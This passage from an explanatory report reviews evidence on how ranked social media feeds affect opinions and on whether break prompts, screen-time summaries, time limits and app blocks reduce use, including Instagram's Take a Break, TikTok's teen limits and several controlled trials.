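
Switching on the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched it on thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched it on were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all the shift, though the sample is too small to be sure.

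Neither experiment changed partisanship or affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The results make sense together if the feed affects which issues people think about and how they interpret the news, without giving them a new reason to like or dislike a party.

The team also collected the first 100 posts from each type of feed for 784 participants. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32% and 33%. The ranked feed still had about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with about twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The two feeds differed much more in their sources than in their political balance. Posts by news organisations fell from 27% of the chronological feed to 11% of the ranked one, while posts by political activists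 rose from 22% to 27%. Opinions may have shifted because people saw more posts by conservative activists, less conventional news, or both, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The study also does not show that ranked feeds generally push people to the right. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted as an outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that X promoted whatever political content was most engaging, which in that setting happened to be conservative. The same kind of ranking might favour the left in another country or on another platform. X has also changed its algorithm many times since 2023.

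### Why switching off did not undo it

If the algorithm's effect came only from the posts it was showing that week, switching it off should have moved opinions about 0.12 SD in a liberal direction. Instead, they moved 0.02 SD in a conservative direction. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Among the 2,387 participants whose followed accounts they could see, those who switched the algorithm on later followed more conservative accounts (+0.17 SD), especially conservative activists (+0.18 SD), but did not follow additional liberal accounts or news outlets. Those who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same mix of accounts.

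Suppose a user who follows 50 accounts switches to the ranked feed, where they find and follow ten activists who post constantly. If the user later returns to the chronological feed, it will show every post by those ten, so the ranking will still affect what the user sees. The team checked for this by looking at the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these feeds than in those of people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60%.

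This explanation fits the data well, but the experiment did not test it directly. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for one group and then off again, to see whether any change in their opinions lasted. Opinions might also persist simply because someone who has changed their mind about Ukraine doesn't change it back when the posts stop. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to ranking. They were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news than the other participants. Adjusting for such differences did not alter the results, but it cannot account for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control what one sees.

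Whichever explanation is right, an experiment that removes an algorithm measures only the effect the algorithm is still having. In the 2020 Facebook trial, users in both arms had acquired their friends, pages, groups and opinions over years of ranked feeds. Any effects the ranking had already had were the same in both arms, so they cancelled out in the comparison. A regulator can use the trial to predict the effect of three months of chronological feeds, but not to infer what Facebook's users would think today if the company had never ranked their posts.

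Deactivation experiments, which remove the followed accounts along with the ranking, have had some political effect. Deactivating Facebook reduced polarisation in 2018 and lowered reported net votes for Trump in 2020, although the 2020 result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Nyhan and colleagues, however, found no sign that their results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. If years of ranking had made people's attitudes harder to change, newer users might have responded more. Nobody has run the switching-on experiment on Facebook, where people mostly connect with those they already know, so it is also unclear whether X's pattern applies there.

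### Changing everyone's feed at once

According to Iyer, one reason Guess's team gave for finding no effect was that the few thousand people with a new feed still read posts by friends whose feeds had not changed, so what those friends saw and passed on still depended on the ranking. Germano and colleagues use a similar argument to reconcile their survey results with the 2020 trials. Facebook's 2018 change applied to everyone, so it could alter what people posted as well as what they read, and its effect on extremism seemed to take time to appear.

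In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a simulation to try to estimate such collective effects. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determines which posts each user sees, and the other determines whether the user retweets them. This let the team give every simulated user a chronological feed without changing their retweeting habits. Users then spread their retweets over more accounts, and the debate split less sharply into groups of accounts with separate audiences. This happened in every simulated month, with a modest loss of engagement.

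The result partly follows from the model's design, since its ranked feed shows people what similar users have retweeted, and removing that ranking is bound to mix audiences. The model also reproduced changes in real segregation only moderately well (a correlation of 0.61) and tended to overestimate its level. The outcome is who retweets whom, which no experiment on individuals could have measured. But retweeting is not an attitude, and two audiences that read more of the same accounts may dislike each other as much as before.

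## Break prompts and screen-time summaries

Platforms can respond to complaints about overuse without changing the ranking, by telling people how long they have been scrolling and suggesting that they stop. Break prompts do this during a session, and screen-time summaries do it afterwards, on a dashboard or in a weekly notice. Both are easy for platforms to introduce because they leave the decision to users, who can easily ignore them.

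### What appears on the screen

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced the app's best-known prompt, Take a Break, in December 2021 in *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online*. People who had scrolled for a certain time would see a message suggesting a break, expert tips, and an invitation to set reminders for the future. Other apps and phones have similar tools.

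| Tool | Trigger | Message | How the user gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Take a Break | A session longer than a set length | Pause for ten minutes | Dismiss or snooze it |
| Instagram's notice for Teen Accounts | 60 minutes of use in a day | Leave the app | Dismiss it |
| YouTube's break reminder | A viewing time the user chooses (on by default for under-18s) | Take a break; the video pauses | Dismiss it or press play |
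| iPhone's weekly Screen Time notice | Once a week | Average daily use, compared with the week before | Swipe it away |
| Android's Digital Wellbeing dashboard | None; the user has to open it | Minutes in each app and number of unlocks | Close it |

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a critical test of Instagram's protections by a children's advocacy group, describes the 60-minute notice as one of the safety features Meta advertises. The notice is a reminder and does not lock the app, as Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026) points out. TikTok puts break videos in the feed and sets a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers. Some reminders come from other users. Jamaica Gleaner's *Disrupting the scroll* (2026) profiles Olivia Yokubonis, who posts as Olivia Unplugged and tells viewers they may not remember what they watched two videos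 ago.

### Why a prompt might work, and where it can fail

The theory behind break prompts and screen-time summaries is that people lose track of time and will stop once they know how much has passed. In the Jamaica Gleaner's example, a break that feels like 10 minutes has lasted closer to 30. Accurate information should be enough if losing track of time is the whole problem.

The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues suggests a second way for a prompt to help. Someone may know that it is late and keep swiping because each video appeals to the impulsive self. An interruption gives the reflective self a chance to act, even if the message contains no new information. A weekly summary can't do this, because users aren't scrolling when they read it. A prompt is a nuisance if it arrives while the user still values the next post, but after that point it can cut off the part of the session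 the user would regret. Engineers can't observe which phase a user is in, so they time prompts by the clock.

For a prompt to reduce use, four things have to happen:

1. The user or the company switches it on.
2. It appears, and the user takes it in before swiping it away.
3. The user stops.
4. The user does not make up the time later, in the same app or another one.

Break prompts can save little time overall even if no single step goes especially badly, because the losses at each step multiply. In an invented example of 1,000 long sessions, the user has a prompt switched on in 500, reads it in 400, and stops ten minutes earlier than they otherwise would have in 100. If those users spend four of the ten minutes scrolling later that evening, the prompt saves 600 minutes in total, or an average of 36 seconds a session.

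### Instagram's "Take a Break"

In Instagram's case, the first step went very badly. In his post, published the day before he testified to Congress about social media's effects on young people, Mosseri reported that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on. Instagram would also send teenagers notifications suggesting they set the reminders.

An internal Meta document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used Take a Break, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The figure came out in August 2026 in a federal trial in Oakland, California, where four states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook children and of misleading the public about the dangers. The trial was one of several such cases in 2026, and in another a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent. Mosseri confirmed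 that Meta had never disclosed the figure and that parents had no way of knowing it.

Both percentages can be true because they are shares of different groups. If 1.8% of teenagers turn the reminders on, that is 180 out of every 10,000. If 90% of those 180 keep them on, 162 still have reminders. Mosseri's post gave the 90% figure, which counts only teenagers who had turned the reminders on. The 162 who kept them are 1.6% of all 10,000.

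The 90% figure would have been weak evidence even if everyone had adopted the tool, because people leave a setting on not only when they find it useful but also when they have forgotten about it or are used to dismissing the message. Meta would have needed to report how often teenagers stopped scrolling when the reminder appeared.

Testimony from George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, suggests that few did. His team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched the tool on and then taken the break, or fewer than 17 of the 10,000, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. If the 180 adopters were counted at about the same time, fewer than one in ten of them took a break. However, press reports differ on what the smaller figure measures. Novaknown reports that 0.18% of teenagers activated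 the feature at all in the first half of 2022, which would make uptake then a tenth of the 1.8% in the internal document.

Volichenko's team argued for switching the tool on automatically for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use a feature that is on by default than one they have to turn on, but they did not get approval. Volichenko told the jury that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," according to *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026). Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. He said there was a lot of fear that such a default would cause large declines in them, which several levels of managers would have to explain to their superiors. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* quotes him as expecting a "notable negative impact" on engagement. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's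 director of product design, conceded that the company knew fewer people would use the tools if they were off by default.

This testimony is indirect evidence that break prompts can work, because managers who thought teenagers would ignore the reminders would have had no reason to worry about the metrics. But their worry does not establish that a default reminder would have reduced use, or by how many minutes.

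Meta made Take a Break the default in September 2024, when it introduced Teen Accounts, and under-16s now need a parent's consent to switch it off. The states pointed out that this was nearly three years after the feature's launch, and after they had sued in 2023. Mosseri replied that the change had made the low early uptake "entirely moot". He said the prompts had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that he wished the company had fixed the feature sooner. He objected to the focus on one tool among many, since "there are no silver bullets". He also denied that Instagram had stalled, and The Jerusalem Post (2026) quotes him as saying that "most teens didn't want it" and that "we decided to push forward with it anyway".

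Low uptake of an optional setting is poor evidence that people don't want it, since many never find it. Quiet Mode, which silences late-night notifications, reached 8.7% of teenagers, and Volichenko blamed the low uptake on the setting being hard to find. Mosseri's broader defence is stronger. Meta's lawyer noted that even a tiny percentage of Instagram's teenagers is hundreds of thousands of people, and Volichenko agreed. When the lawyer asked whether the announcement of the team's results had been a sham, Volichenko said it was accurate but the team's goal had not been ambitious enough.

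The lawyer also got Volichenko to accept that a teenager who opens Instagram many times a day, for a few minutes each time, may have a serious problem with it and never scroll long enough to trigger a session reminder. No default setting can fix this. The 60-minute daily notice would reach that teenager, but only once a day.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, called Take a Break "designed to fail" because most people never change a default setting and because users could snooze the reminder. The first reason no longer applies to teenagers, but they can still dismiss the current reminder. In 2025 Meta said that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on. Like the 90% in 2021, this figure is the share of people who left a setting alone, and this time many of them would have needed a parent's permission to change it. Instagram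 could measure the reminder's effect by leaving it off for a random sample of teenagers and comparing their time on the app with other teenagers'.

### What trials of reminders and summaries found

Academics have run such comparisons on a much smaller scale, and their results suggest that information alone does little to reduce screen time. Loid, Täht and Rozgonjuk (2020) randomly divided 73 people into three groups. Two groups installed an app that tracked their phone use. After three weeks, one of them set the app to send notifications about excessive use, tailored to each person's pattern, while the other continued with tracking alone. After another month, the notifications had reduced neither screen time nor how often people checked their phones.

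A trial by Zimmermann and Sobolev (2023), in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, had similar results. They asked 112 students to turn their phone screens grey, commit to time limits, or only monitor their own use. Grey screens cut screen time immediately, while time limits cut it less and more gradually. The students who only monitored their use did not reduce it over three weeks of seeing their own totals, according to an earlier version of the study, *Digital Nudges for Screen Time Reduction* (2021). Monitoring was the control condition, so the trial had no untracked group for comparison.

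These trials are too small to rule out a modest benefit. If Loid and colleagues' groups were of equal size, a comparison of two of them could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If a notification had cut use by a few minutes a day, the effect would have gone undetected.

A more recent trial, reported in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026), tested Wellspent, an iPhone app that interrupts scrolling with a full-screen reminder once a session exceeds a length the user has chosen. The user can then quit or carry on. The researchers recruited 70 adults with an average age of 26, most of whom named Instagram as their most problematic app, and gave half of them the reminders. Over three weeks, this group's daily time on their most problematic app fell by about 29 minutes relative to the control group.

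That is a large effect for a message that people can dismiss, and a platform's own prompt would probably have a smaller one. The participants had signed up for a study of a tool to control their social media use, and they chose the apps, the timing and even the tone of the messages. Only 45 of the 70 supplied usable screen-time figures. The reminder group also started higher than the control group, at 77 minutes a day against 59, so some of its fall may be a return to normal after an unusually heavy week. By the third week it averaged 46 minutes, 17 fewer than the control group's 63. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the app, and another worked there as a student during the trial.

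The trial also measured how often people heeded the reminders, the third of the four steps. In the first week with reminders, people stayed out of the app for at least a minute after 33% of them. This is a lenient measure, since someone who came back after two minutes still counted as having heeded the reminder. The app issued 19,522 reminders that week, or roughly 80 per person per day, which is more than most platforms would send. Participants complained of a bug that made reminders reappear after they had dismissed them, which may account for some of that number. The trial has no data on the fourth step, because it recorded time on only one app and people may have moved to another.

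The Wellspent result also shows how much it matters whether people turn reminders on. If 1.8% of teenagers had reminders and each saved 29 minutes a day, the average over all teenagers would fall by about half a minute. Turning reminders on by default would give them to more than fifty times as many people, but the total time saved would grow by a smaller factor, because people who never asked for a reminder will probably ignore more of them.

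Another trial shows why the choice of control group matters. *A Mobile Intervention for Self-Efficacious and Goal-Directed Smartphone Use* tested an app that made 232 people more aware of their phone use and helped them set goals. Their screen time fell, but no more than in a comparison group that did a "digital detox". Both treatments may have worked, or people who join a study about phone overuse may cut down regardless of which treatment they get.

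Prompts may work better if they appear when people open an app and require a response. In *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, teenagers who had to state how long they planned to stay, or to wait briefly, used social media over a third less than before. Those measures add friction as well as information.

None of this shows that people feel better. Zimmermann and Sobolev found no immediate effect on wellbeing or academic performance, even though two of their three groups spent less time on their phones. An earlier paper from the Wellspent trial found no overall effect on wellbeing, mood or stress. Stress did fall among people who had found their phone use most problematic at the start, but they were a subgroup of an already small sample. These null results are weak evidence of no effect. With 35 people in each group, the Wellspent trial could reliably detect only improvements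 of about 0.7 SD or more, which is more than ten times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020.

Some trials measure problematic use (use that people struggle to control) as well as time and mood. Loid and colleagues found no change in problematic use. The main outcome in the Wellspent trial was a six-question scale of problematic social media use, and scores on it did not improve significantly. Answers to a single question about problematic phone use did improve significantly, but the researchers had not registered that measure in advance.

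### A sleep reminder that kept people up

The largest test of a reminder was on the Chinese short-video platform that Luo, Yao and Zhang studied, and the reminder had the opposite of its intended effect. The platform has over 400 million daily users. A typical user is served about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours on the app. The platform recruited 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, to record videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

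The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to receive it, and Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 of them alongside 100,000 of the rest. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking of a reminder video for the treated users became:

score = usual score + b

The platform boosted reminders by a small constant, b, whose value it has not revealed. The boost lifted some reminders high enough to reach the feed but did not guarantee them a place. Once a user had received one reminder, the boost stopped for that user. In the treated group, 18.5% of users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% in the control group, where the videos got no boost.

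During the campaign week, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Most of the treated group never saw a reminder. If the whole difference came from those who did, their late-night use rose by 93% and their total use by 13.5%. The treated group's total use stayed nearly 1% higher for about six weeks after the campaign, and its late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

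A 30-second video can hardly keep people up for two months by itself. Luo and colleagues think it did so by changing what the platform showed next:

1. The system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, so it rarely showed them such videos.
2. The boost put a celebrity in front of them.
3. Some of them watched. Watching a video to the end counts in its favour even if its message is "go to bed".
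4. These responses were unusual enough to change the system's estimate of what the user liked, which their routine viewing had not done.
5. When the boost ended, the new estimate remained. Feeds carried more celebrity entertainment and more of what celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games, anime and sport, and less about books, cars and farming.
6. The feed now suited these users better, so they stayed longer, and their viewing gave the system more data of the same kind.

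Several results support this account. There was no effect among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, was also unaffected, so the celebrities did not simply make people fonder of the platform. Of 38 video categories, those most closely associated with celebrity content gained the most exposure. A message that merely annoyed or amused people would be unlikely to produce that pattern, or an effect that lasted for weeks.

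The evidence that use rose is much stronger than the evidence for why. Celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% of recommended videos to about 2.04% in the eight weeks after the campaign. Even if all of that change fell on the people who saw a reminder because of the boost, their share would be only about 2.1%. Most of the extra viewing would therefore have to come from the platform choosing better videos within each category. Luo and colleagues infer that it did because people watched more of what the platform recommended in nearly every category. They also expected the feeds of users with moderate earlier exposure to celebrity videos to change most. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Some of the shift in the feed could also result from people staying up later. If people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m., anyone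 who stays up for any reason will get a feed with more of both.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the celebrities who gave it. Some viewers may have taken the advice and gone to sleep, but the average would not show this if a larger effect in the other direction outweighed it. To separate the two effects, the platform would have needed a third group that saw equally appealing videos of the same celebrities talking about something else.

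The mechanism mostly does not apply to plain text prompts. A box reading "Time for a break?" has no celebrity, topic or style from which the system could learn a user's taste, and it doesn't compete with videos for a place in the feed. The system need not treat dismissing it as a sign of interest. Luo and colleagues did not test interface prompts, so their result gives no reason to expect Instagram's notice or YouTube's reminder to increase use. Such prompts are more likely to fail because people have them switched off or swipe them away.

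The warning does apply to video reminders, including TikTok's and those by creators such as Yokubonis. The more charming the reminder, the longer people will watch it, and the more the system may learn about what else would keep them watching. A platform could probably prevent this by excluding responses to reminder videos from the data it uses to update each user's profile. It would also have to run its test for long enough. A trial that recorded only how many people watched the sleep reminders to the end would have made the campaign look successful.

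## Time limits and added friction

Time limits and added friction make it harder to carry on using an app, whereas a break prompt only suggests stopping. The user may have to type a code, wait a few seconds or do without the app until the next day. Some of these tools also let people decide in advance, which makes them what economists call commitment devices. For example, someone who expects to scroll too long at midnight can set a limit at breakfast, when they are thinking more carefully.

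The main kinds, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. A limit that the user can dismiss with a tap, such as an iPhone's standard app limit.
2. A limit that asks for a passcode, such as TikTok's for teenagers.
3. A forced pause before an app opens, after which the user can go in or back out.
4. A daily limit that the user cannot lift until the next day.
5. A full block lasting days or weeks.

The order is only rough, because a pause every time an app opens may deter someone who checks it fifty times a day more than a single passcode would.

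### TikTok's 60-minute limit

TikTok's 60-minute daily limit for teenagers is on by default, so it avoided the low uptake of Instagram's Take a Break. A teenager who reaches the limit has to enter a passcode to keep watching. When TikTok tested the tool, teenagers' average use fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. Some teenagers must have kept watching past the limit, since the average stayed above 60 minutes.

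These figures come from internal TikTok material that became public through faulty redactions in Kentucky's complaint against the company, according to *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024). Fourteen state attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024 after investigating it for more than two years. They had signed confidentiality agreements, so they blacked out the internal material in their complaints. Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the hidden text from Kentucky's complaint, which a judge then sealed.

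According to those pages, TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." An executive called the app's break videos a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and listed default time limits among the safeguards the company had introduced voluntarily. He has a point about context, because the pages are mostly state lawyers' summaries of TikTok's documents and omit how long the test lasted and whether it had a control group. But his objection is stronger for the quotations than for the test result, and his statement included no other figures.

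In November 2025, TikTok replaced its screen-time settings page with one that awards badges to people who keep to a limit or stay off the app at night. TikTok (2025) cites research suggesting that restrictive approaches can be "punitive and counterproductive". It reports that more people return to the new page than to the old one, but does not report whether they watch less.

### Payments and self-set limits

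*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a much more informative trial of time limits. In spring 2020 the researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an app, Phone Dashboard, that recorded what they had open. The researchers tracked time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, where participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day in total.

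The team randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other. A quarter of participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That works out at $2.50 for every hour not spent on the apps. The other treatment, which 60% received, let people set their own daily limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day.

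Most people in the limit group could "snooze" a limit to get more time that day, either immediately or after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, depending on the version they were randomly assigned. The other fifth could get more time that day only by permanently abandoning the limits.

During the three paid weeks, the bonus group used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group. After the payments ended, the group's use was still 19 minutes a day lower for the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the three weeks after that. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

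Compliance was high for a voluntary tool. In the final three weeks, 78% of the limit group still had limits tighter than their earlier use. They would have saved about 53 minutes a day if they had kept strictly to their limits, but they saved less than half of that, mainly because they snoozed the limits. Only 5.6% of participants dropped out after learning which group they were in.

People spent much of the time saved by the limits on other screens. The limit group spent 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps and reported spending about 4 more on the same services on other devices, so their total screen time may have fallen by only about 6 minutes a day. The bonus group showed no detectable shift to other apps and reported using the services less on other devices too. Allcott and colleagues do not explain this difference. Perhaps the payment made people try to change their habits, while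 the limits only led them to switch apps.

Both the bonus group and the limits group reported fewer signs of phone addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended. Wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations with the bonus and 0.04 with the limits. Before correction for multiple tests, only the bonus effect was statistically significant. The gains came mostly from better concentration. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

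### The habit model

The experiment's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps. The limits reduced use by only 16%, and the 31% figure is nearly twice as high because it comes from a model that accounts for habit.

In the model, people use an app more than they would have planned to, and using it today makes them want it more later. The simplest version comes down to two equations, with each period lasting three weeks:

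habit next period = ρ × (habit now + use now)

use now = B + G + λ × habit now

B is the use a person with no habit would choose in advance. G is the extra use caused by temptation in the moment. ρ sets how much of the habit carries over into the next period, and λ sets how strongly habit drives use.

The habit estimates come from the bonus. Use fell by 56 minutes during the paid weeks and was still 19 minutes lower in the next period, so about 34% of the change carried over. The rate at which the effect faded after that gives a ρ of about 0.30 and a λ of about 1.15. Allcott and colleagues estimate G from the limits, which they assume removed all temptation. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks.

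Someone free of temptation would use the apps less, which would weaken the habit, which would reduce use further. Once this process has settled:

long-run cut = G / (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of the 153 minutes people started with.

The experiment casts some doubt on the last step. If the equations are right, the limits' effect should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three-week period to about 33, 38 and 41 minutes in the next three. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have lost the motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to payments and to limits. The estimate could also be too low, because people who kept snoozing had not escaped temptation. The 31% is therefore a plausible projection, unlike the 16%, which is the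 measured effect of one tool.

Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a 2026 summary of the research, attributes about a third of social media use to "digital addiction". The term here means habit combined with poor self-control, not a clinical diagnosis. The lasting effect of the bonus could also have other explanations. For example, people who spend three weeks away from an app may lose touch with some of their contacts there and have less reason to return.

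### A pause before the app opens

Developer Frederik Riedel built an app called one sec to curb his own use of Instagram, according to TIME. Each time a user tries to open an app they have selected, one sec first shows an animation, such as a breathing exercise, for six seconds by default. It then displays recent usage figures and buttons to continue or back out.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 new users of the app for six weeks. People backed out of 36% of their attempts to open a target app, and by the end they made 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, the two effects cut actual openings by 57%. In a separate online experiment with 500 people, the app's option to back out had a larger effect than its delay. Much of the benefit may therefore come from offering an easy exit at the right moment,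 which requires very little friction.

These numbers count openings, and someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time. The fall in attempts is also measured against the same people's first week, and some of them might have cut down without the app.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, followed 1,039 existing users of an app that adds a pause before target apps open, for an average of 13 weeks. Users tried to open the target apps less and less often, but they went through with a growing share of their attempts. The researchers interpret this as more intentional use, but it could also mean that people had got used to waiting through the pause. Many users temporarily switched the tool off, and their use of the target apps seemed to rise during these breaks and fall again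 afterwards. Because the team recruited through a banner inside the app, the sample excludes everyone who had already stopped using it.

Neither study can show whether users switched to other apps, since one sec logs only attempts to open the apps a user has chosen. Evidence on wellbeing is also limited. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation that covers both studies, reports that users became more satisfied with their phone use, but this is not a measure of mental health. Riedel, who sells the app, co-authored both studies.

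### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger measure in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. They asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone users to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls, texts and computers still worked. Half of the participants started at once, and the others served as a control group for two weeks before starting.

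Only 266 people set up the block, and 119, about a quarter of those who had agreed to it, kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. A third of participants did not complete all three surveys. Average phone use in the first group still fell by about half, from 314 minutes a day to 161. Two weeks after the block ended, average use had risen to 265 minutes, a partial rebound like the one after the bonus payments.

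Wellbeing, mental health and performance on a computer test of attention all improved. Castelo and colleagues put the gain in mental health at 0.57, but they divided the average change by the spread of individual changes rather than by the usual SD across people. On the usual scale, their published means and standard errors imply gains of roughly 0.4 SD for mental health and 0.3 SD for wellbeing, after subtracting the control group's small changes. These effects are still several times larger than the 0.06 SD from leaving Facebook in 2020.

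The paper compares the improvement in depression symptoms favourably with that from antidepressants. This is misleading, because drug trials usually measure the benefit over a placebo, and this trial had no placebo. Participants knew the trial was testing whether phones affect wellbeing, so they may have reported the improvement they expected.

The results for people who did not keep the block on add to this worry. On the paper's own scale, mental health improved by 0.56 across everyone who completed the surveys and by 0.68 among those who kept the block on. That implies a gain of about 0.5 for the rest, some of whom never set it up. The researchers conclude that partly reducing mobile internet use may be enough. Expecting to feel better would produce the same pattern, though it is a less likely explanation for the better attention scores.

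Participants reported spending less time on news, television and YouTube across all their devices, and more time socialising in person, exercising and being outdoors. If those reports are accurate, participants did not simply move to a laptop. But the block covered maps, email and everything else as well as social media, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from losing the feeds.

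### Whether stronger tools work better

In these studies, stronger tools reduced use more. TikTok's passcode cut it by about 1%, self-set limits by 16% and the full block by about half. However, the studies had different participants and measured different things, so the strength of the tool may not be the main reason why the results differ.

Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023), in *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools*, reviewed research published up to mid-2021 on timers, blockers and similar tools. Their meta-analysis found a small to medium reduction in time spent on the apps, sites or devices that people wanted to use less. This result is not conclusive, because the underlying evidence is weak. The 43 studies they found had a median of 36 participants, and most lasted three weeks or less. Many had no control group, and few followed people up afterwards. If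 small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished, the true average effect is smaller than this estimate.

The review gives no overall rates of compliance or dropout, and only 11 of the 43 studies measured whether people abandoned the tool. Few measured anything like wellbeing; four looked at stress, for example, and four at focus. Substitution is hard to judge because most tools cover a single device, while many people use both a phone and a computer.

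Direct comparisons of weaker and stronger restrictions favour moderate ones. In one of the reviewed studies, 36 students tried different versions of an app called GoalKeeper in turn. Haliburton and colleagues report that light restrictions best balanced effectiveness with a tolerable experience. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial that assigned people to give up their phones for a week, use them an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both changes raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were larger and steadier among those who had only cut down. However, the participants estimated their own phone use, and such estimates are unreliable.

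Strict tools can fail because people abandon them. A user may want to stop scrolling through Facebook's feed but still read a local group there, and a block prevents both. *Understanding Personal Digital Self-Control Struggles in the ‘Reducing Digital Distraction’ Workshop* gives this as one reason people have mixed feelings about being locked out. A study of over 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool for reducing time online, raised doubts about whether people who drop a strict setting ever go back to it, although they expect to.

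Very weak tools, by contrast, may not change habits for long. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested built-in iPhone features that people could easily switch off, and participants' old patterns of use began to return after a few days. The best tool for most people is therefore probably annoying enough to interrupt a habit but not so annoying that they uninstall it. The random snooze delays in Phone Dashboard are a good way to look for that balance, because they varied the strictness of a single tool among similar people. *Digital Addiction* does not report the results for each delay, which the team left for a separate paper.

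### Volunteers and ordinary users

Most of these participants wanted to use their phones less. In the mobile internet trial, 83% rated their motivation to cut down at 5 or more out of 7, but only a quarter complied. People who install one sec have already decided they have a problem, and many studies in the meta-analysis recruited only people who thought they overused their devices. Less motivated people would probably set looser limits and give up sooner.

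The participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were closer to ordinary users, since the adverts had not mentioned phones. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and 34% had no interest at all in setting limits. But only 5,320 of the 3.3 million people who saw an advert installed the app and finished the first questionnaire, and participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general. Here too, the benefits depended on motivation, as an index of the survey outcomes, including addiction and wellbeing, improved two to three times as much among people who were keener than average to cut down.

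The researchers' help probably mattered too. Their surveys asked people what limits they would like and then encouraged them to set those limits immediately. Allcott and colleagues expect that the same tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. Before the experiment, only about 5% of the people they surveyed used any app to limit their phone time, but after trying the limits, participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep them for three weeks.

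TikTok's test is the only one of these studies to cover ordinary teenagers who had not asked for a limit, and it found almost no effect. It's unclear whether that was because they didn't want to stop or because the passcode was too easy to get past. The studies of volunteers can't show which, and the meta-analysis excluded tools that parents impose on children. The volunteer studies are also a poor basis for predicting the effects of legally required night-time blocks, which apply to people who would not have chosen them and who may try harder to get round them.

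## How a feed can be ranked for balanced exposure

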